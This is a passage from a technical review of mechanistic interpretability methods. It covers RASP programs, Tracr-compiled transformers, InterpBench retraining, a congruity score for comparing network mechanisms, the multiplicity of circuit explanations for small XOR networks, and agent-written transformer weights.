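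Zhang and Li surveyed standard transformers and found only summaries that can be combined. This fits the associative algorithm, but they caution that such a pattern in a network's predictions does not establish how the network updates its state. One transformer learned a summary that cannot be combined after they modified it to feed information from earlier positions back into the network.

Other follow-up work gives reasons to doubt that transformers learn one general algorithm. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers trained on $S_5$ seem to learn largely separate solutions for different list lengths, whereas the associative construction uses the same layers for every length. The training signal also matters. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turns the task into Python code that shuffles variables, and transformers solved it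 only when the training data revealed the state often. Li and colleagues' models received the correct state after every shuffle, information that ordinary text rarely supplies.

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow situations described in words. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests they work differently. In its experiments, language models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was known, instead of building up the state as they read.

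## Compiled transformers: testing the comparison methods on known mechanisms

Researchers use attention maps, probes and patching to infer how a trained network works, but they rarely have an independent way to check the answer. They can test these methods on networks whose mechanism is known because someone wrote it into the weights. This requires a quick way to build many such networks and a way to make them resemble trained ones closely enough for the test to be fair.

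### RASP, a language for constructions

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value per position. A program can apply any function to each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. It moves information between positions with two operations that together make up an attention head. The first, `select`, compares a value at each reading position with a value at every position and returns a table of yes/no values, which serves as the attention map. The second, `aggregate`, averages another variable over the positions marked "yes".

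The following program reverses a sequence.

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(everywhere, is_first)
source  = length - 1 - indices
flip    = select(indices, source, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Here `indices` contains the position numbers, starting from 0, and `everywhere` marks every pair of positions. `is_first` is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. A transformer has no built-in record of its input's length, so the first line computes it as the reciprocal of the average of `is_first`. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) gives an example with five tokens, where the average is 0.2 and its reciprocal is 5.

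| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | d | e |
| `is_first` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all positions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| `length` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `source` | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `reverse` | e | d | c | b | a |

The second average depends on the first, so the program needs two layers with one head each. It also needs a transformer without a causal mask, since the first positions have to attend to the last ones.

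*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes the standard way to turn a selector into queries and keys. The query is all zeros except for a 1 that marks the reader's value. The key has a 1 for each reader value that satisfies the comparison, so the dot product is 1 when the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. In `flip`, position 0 has the query (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which matches only the key of position 4. If the comparison were "at or before the reader", position 3 would have the key (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), because readers at positions 3 and 4 would both select it. With large enough weights, the softmax divides nearly all the attention evenly among the matches.

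### Programs compared with trained attention

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, including reversing, counting, sorting and bracket matching. For each task, they trained four transformers with the number of layers and heads the program needs. The best of the four was over 99.5% accurate on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth. They highlight two tasks on which the trained attention closely resembled the program's.

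The better match was on a counting task, in which each position must report how often its token occurs in the input. The input begins with a start symbol. In the program, each position attends equally to the start symbol and to all copies of its own token, and the value is 1 at the start symbol and 0 elsewhere. With four copies, the average value is 1/5, and its reciprocal minus one is 4. The trained head showed the same pattern.

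The match was only partial on reversal. The second-layer head read the opposite position, as `flip` does, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of attending evenly. Weiss and colleagues conclude that it had learned another way to compute the length. The first-layer head may copy the last position's number, which is the length minus one, the quantity the program uses to calculate `source`. A head can find the last position without knowing the length by giving later positions higher scores.

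We could test this with an interchange intervention, running the model on five tokens but replacing the first head's output with its output from a run on four tokens. If that output encodes the length, position 0 should return d instead of e.

Sorting shows a clear mismatch between the program and the trained models. The program needs two layers, but models with only one still averaged 99.0% accuracy, and their attention was fairly uniform. Weiss and colleagues suggest that these models count how often each token occurs and use the counts to work out which token belongs at each position. This is possible because the task has a fixed alphabet of 100 tokens. For reversal, by contrast, removing a layer reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%.

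Weiss and colleagues also trained models on three of the harder tasks, adding a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. All three models were at least 99% accurate and learned attention maps similar to the program's. As with the attention bonus of Baherwani and colleagues, this shows that training can produce the pattern with help, but not that it would do so without it.

### Tracr and its tidy variables

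Weiss and colleagues could determine the layers and heads a program needs, but they did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, automated this last part with a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers. It proceeds in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and how they depend on each other.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
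3. It translates each operation separately into an attention head or a feed-forward block.
4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the network's vectors, perpendicular to those of all other variables.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The fifth step makes compiled models easy to read but unlike trained ones. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are an x. Of the 14 entries in its vectors, 12 encode the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the answer. Trained networks usually store more variables than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*.

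Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing these vectors. They froze the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which maps the long vectors to shorter ones. For the x-counting program, vectors with six entries were enough to keep the original performance. The compressed vectors left out the letters the task does not need.

In the compiled sorting model, the first layer counts how many tokens are smaller than each token to find its place in the sorted list, and the second layer moves the token there. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The compiled model records a token's place as a list of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed model seemed to use one number whose size gives the place.

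Lindner and colleagues conclude that the program then no longer exactly describes the model. But the compressed model apparently still computes the same intermediate quantity, the place of each token, so a probe for that quantity could succeed where a direct comparison of vectors fails.

### InterpBench and realistic weights

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, so a method might work on these models and fail on ordinary ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training new networks to copy a compiled model's mechanism. The collection has 86 transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "John gave the drink to" with the recipient's name.

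They start by assigning each head and feed-forward part of the compiled model to a counterpart in a randomly initialised transformer. During training, they make the same interchange in both networks and penalise the new network if its output differs from the compiled model's. This existing method, *interchange intervention training*, never tests the parts of the new network that have no counterpart in the compiled model.

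Suppose the task is to compute $3x+2$, and the assigned part does so correctly. Two unassigned parts add $x$ and $-x$ to the output. They cancel, so every interchange on the assigned part gives the predicted answer. But replacing only one of the two with its value from another input changes the output, so these parts are active even though the intended mechanism doesn't include them. Gupta and colleagues therefore also intervene on unassigned parts and penalise any change in the output.

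The 16 main models were trained until they passed both kinds of test on all validation examples. Interventions on parts outside the intended mechanism had much less effect in these models than in models trained without the extra penalty. Their weights also looked more like those of ordinary trained models than the weights of Tracr models did. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, they responded more like ordinary models than Tracr models did when parts that a circuit-finding algorithm had judged unimportant were removed.

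Because the mechanisms were known, Gupta and colleagues could rank methods that search for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, clearly beat one version of subnetwork probing, though an earlier comparison of the two methods had been much less clear. A faster, gradient-based method did poorly in its basic form, but an improved version was a strong competitor to ACDC.

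The mechanism is known less completely here than in a Tracr model. Training fixes what each head or feed-forward part contributes but not how it encodes the information, and it guarantees nothing on inputs outside the task. The evidence that a model has the intended mechanism also comes from interchange interventions, so the collection is less suitable for testing whether those interventions can mislead.

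### Six programs for one task

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used these tools to test a new way of deciding whether two networks share a mechanism without first working out what that mechanism is. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates. The table shows three of them on lists of three numbers.

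| Program | 3 1 2 | 1 2 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order, add each position number, check that all results are equal | 3 2 1 → 3 3 3, yes | 2 2 1 → 2 3 3, no |
| Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | 1 2 3, yes | 1 2 2, no |
| Replace each number by how many others are smaller, check for duplicates | 2 0 1, yes | 0 1 1, no |

They compiled each program with Tracr, then used the InterpBench method to train 100 variants of it. The variants had two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer and vectors of length 32 to 2,048. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not show which program a model followed.

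### The congruity score

To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva run them on the same inputs and collect the internal vectors from all layers, $H_1$ for one network and $H_2$ for the other. They then measure how well a matrix can turn each set of vectors into the other:

$$d(H_1,H_2) = \max\Big(\min_A \lVert AH_1 - H_2\rVert,\ \min_B \lVert H_1 - BH_2\rVert\Big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ may not lengthen any vector. Allowing a matrix means that two networks can count as close even if they store the same information in different directions. Both mappings are needed because a network that keeps more information may predict a simpler network's vectors well, but not the other way round.

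A single distance is hard to interpret, so the score compares distances. In each round, Sun and Toneva draw two variants of program 1 and two of program 2. They check whether a variant of program 1 is at least as close to the other variant of its own program as to a variant of program 2, then do the same starting from program 2. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of rounds in which the answer is yes, the *congruity* is

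$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1| .$$

If both sets of variants come from the same program, each share should be about one half, which gives a score of 1. If variants of the same program are always closer to each other, the score is 0.

| Case | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partly distinguishable | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Completely distinguishable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
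| One tight group in the middle of a scattered one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the variants of program 1 are nearly identical, while those of program 2 are scattered around them in all directions. Each variant of program 2 can then be closer to the variants of program 1 than to the other variants of program 2. The two errors offset each other and the score is 1, although the groups are easy to tell apart. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would show this.

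### Agreement within and between the groups

As intended, congruity was high between variants of the same program and low between variants of different programs. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A score of 0.01 means that variants of the same program were closer in about 99.5% of comparisons, and a score of 0.43 means they were closer in about 79%. If the 0.43 average includes each program's comparison with itself, which should score close to 1, different sorting programs averaged only about 0.24.

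This partly validates the score. It identifies which compiled program a network came from, despite large differences in size and shape, and it rates programs that share a routine as more similar. Sun and Toneva take the second result as a sign that congruity could measure how similar two algorithms are.

That conclusion is less secure, because the programs share code as well as ideas. Sun and Toneva assembled them from routines in the InterpBench collection, so the sorting programs may score higher because they use the same compiled sorting routine. Two programs that sort by different methods might score as low as a sorting program and a counting program do. The low score of 0.01 may also understate what sorting and counting programs have in common. In the RASP and Tracr examples, sorting begins by counting how many tokens are smaller than each token, which is also the first step of the third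 program in the table above. If the sorting programs here work the same way, they share an important intermediate quantity with a counting program.

All the variants of a program were also trained to imitate the same compiled network, so they may resemble each other partly because they inherited its arrangement of steps into layers. A stricter test would compile the same algorithm in two different ways and check whether the score is still close to 1. The experiment also does not show how the score behaves for networks that learned their own solutions from examples.

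Sun and Toneva partly address this by comparing how pretrained language models complete "John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this and Pythia models another. Sun and Toneva created variants of a model by altering attention heads that those studies had judged irrelevant. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their internal vectors similar even if their mechanisms differed.

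Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. Congruity between GPT-2's next-word prediction and its part-of-speech labeling was 0.48, slightly higher than among the sorting programs.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance $d$ between internal vectors to the distance $D$ between two mechanisms. They define $D$ by comparing the full sets of networks that implement each mechanism. Simplified, the bounds are

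$$\frac{d - c}{L+1} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d + c' .$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ cover approximation errors and differences between the two networks' outputs, and $L$ measures how strongly the vectors respond to changes in the network. The diameter $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same mechanism. If a mechanism can be implemented in very different ways, $\kappa$ is large and the upper bound is loose. Sun and Toneva deliberately made their variants diverse, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the score than this bound is.

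### Many explanations for one small network

All of this assumes that a network has one mechanism to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested that assumption on plain feed-forward networks (not transformers) small enough to check exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then interpreted each unit in those parts as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement each one. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

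One unit can support several interpretations. For example, if its value is the sum of two binary inputs, A and B, the unit computes OR when we count every value above 0.5 as "on", and AND when we raise the cut-off to 1.5. Both gates can be part of an algorithm for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both".

In this example, the unit holds a count with three possible values, and each interpretation discards part of it. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring every variable to be a logic gate with two values. But allowing variables with more values would also increase the number of candidate explanations.

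Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody knows whether transformers have as many, because nobody can list all the candidates in a network of realistic size.

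### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The XOR study offers several responses. One is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and how to change it, even if other explanations do so equally well. Another is to add requirements. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to show that the parts it omits have no effect. Gupta and colleagues' penalty on unassigned parts enforces something similar during training.

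Sun and Toneva accept that circuits and algorithms do not correspond one to one, so they compare whole families of implementations instead of looking for the one correct description of a single network. They also prove that some ambiguity is unavoidable. Given any two algorithms that always give the same answers, a network can be built that runs both side by side and averages their outputs, and both are then valid descriptions of what happens inside it. If any level of detail is allowed, all networks with the same behaviour count as equivalent, so researchers have to fix a level before asking whether two mechanisms are the same.

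The level in the congruity score depends on which changes to a network count as leaving its mechanism intact. The compiled models determine this for the six programs, but for a pretrained model researchers must decide which parts are irrelevant. Researchers can therefore use the score without naming an algorithm, but they still have to make assumptions about what belongs to the algorithm.

### New ways to write weights in 2026

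Constructions now take much less human work to write. An AI agent designed Ganesan's five-parameter adder, for example, for about a dollar. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had agents write transformer weights directly in code, with no training allowed. Each agent tests the accuracy of its current version and revises the weights, usually for 30 to 50 rounds.

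The agents worked on 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples per task. The agents mostly translated known algorithms into weights. To find the greatest common divisor of $A$ and $B$, for instance, the network repeatedly replaces them with $|A-B|$ and the smaller of $A$ and $B$. 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. A block of three units carries out each step, and the network repeats this block 1,000 times. The test used only three-digit numbers, and Mehta and colleagues warn that perfect scores do not guarantee correct answers on every input.

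They also tested whether the networks were easy to understand. One agent described each network in at most 200 words, and another rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were 100% accurate and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many. This suggests the descriptions captured much of the design, although similar size and accuracy do not prove that the mechanism is the same.

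The experiments cost about $17,500 in total, including a larger set on predicting brain activity, so agents could supply many more known mechanisms for testing comparison methods. But hand-written weights are likely to differ from trained ones as much as Tracr's do, so they would probably need the same kind of retraining that Gupta and colleagues used.

Other projects write programs into pretrained language models. QwenPU, for example, gives a Qwen model extra layers that work as a computer processor and can run a tiny story-writing model as a program. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiles a story generator directly into the added layers, so the system needs one step of the larger model per character, compared with about 25,000 in QwenPU. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but not to build it, and the generator predicts text less well than QwenPU's.

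The generator in LM² is itself a trained network, restricted to whole-number arithmetic so that the added layers can reproduce it exactly. Chawla and Dhiman therefore know every calculation in these layers, but no one has written down the algorithm that the generator learned. The compiled part is easy to locate, because it occupies 40 separate layers and the original model contributes nothing while LM² writes a story. A known program that shared layers and directions with the rest of a language model would be a harder test for circuit-finding methods.
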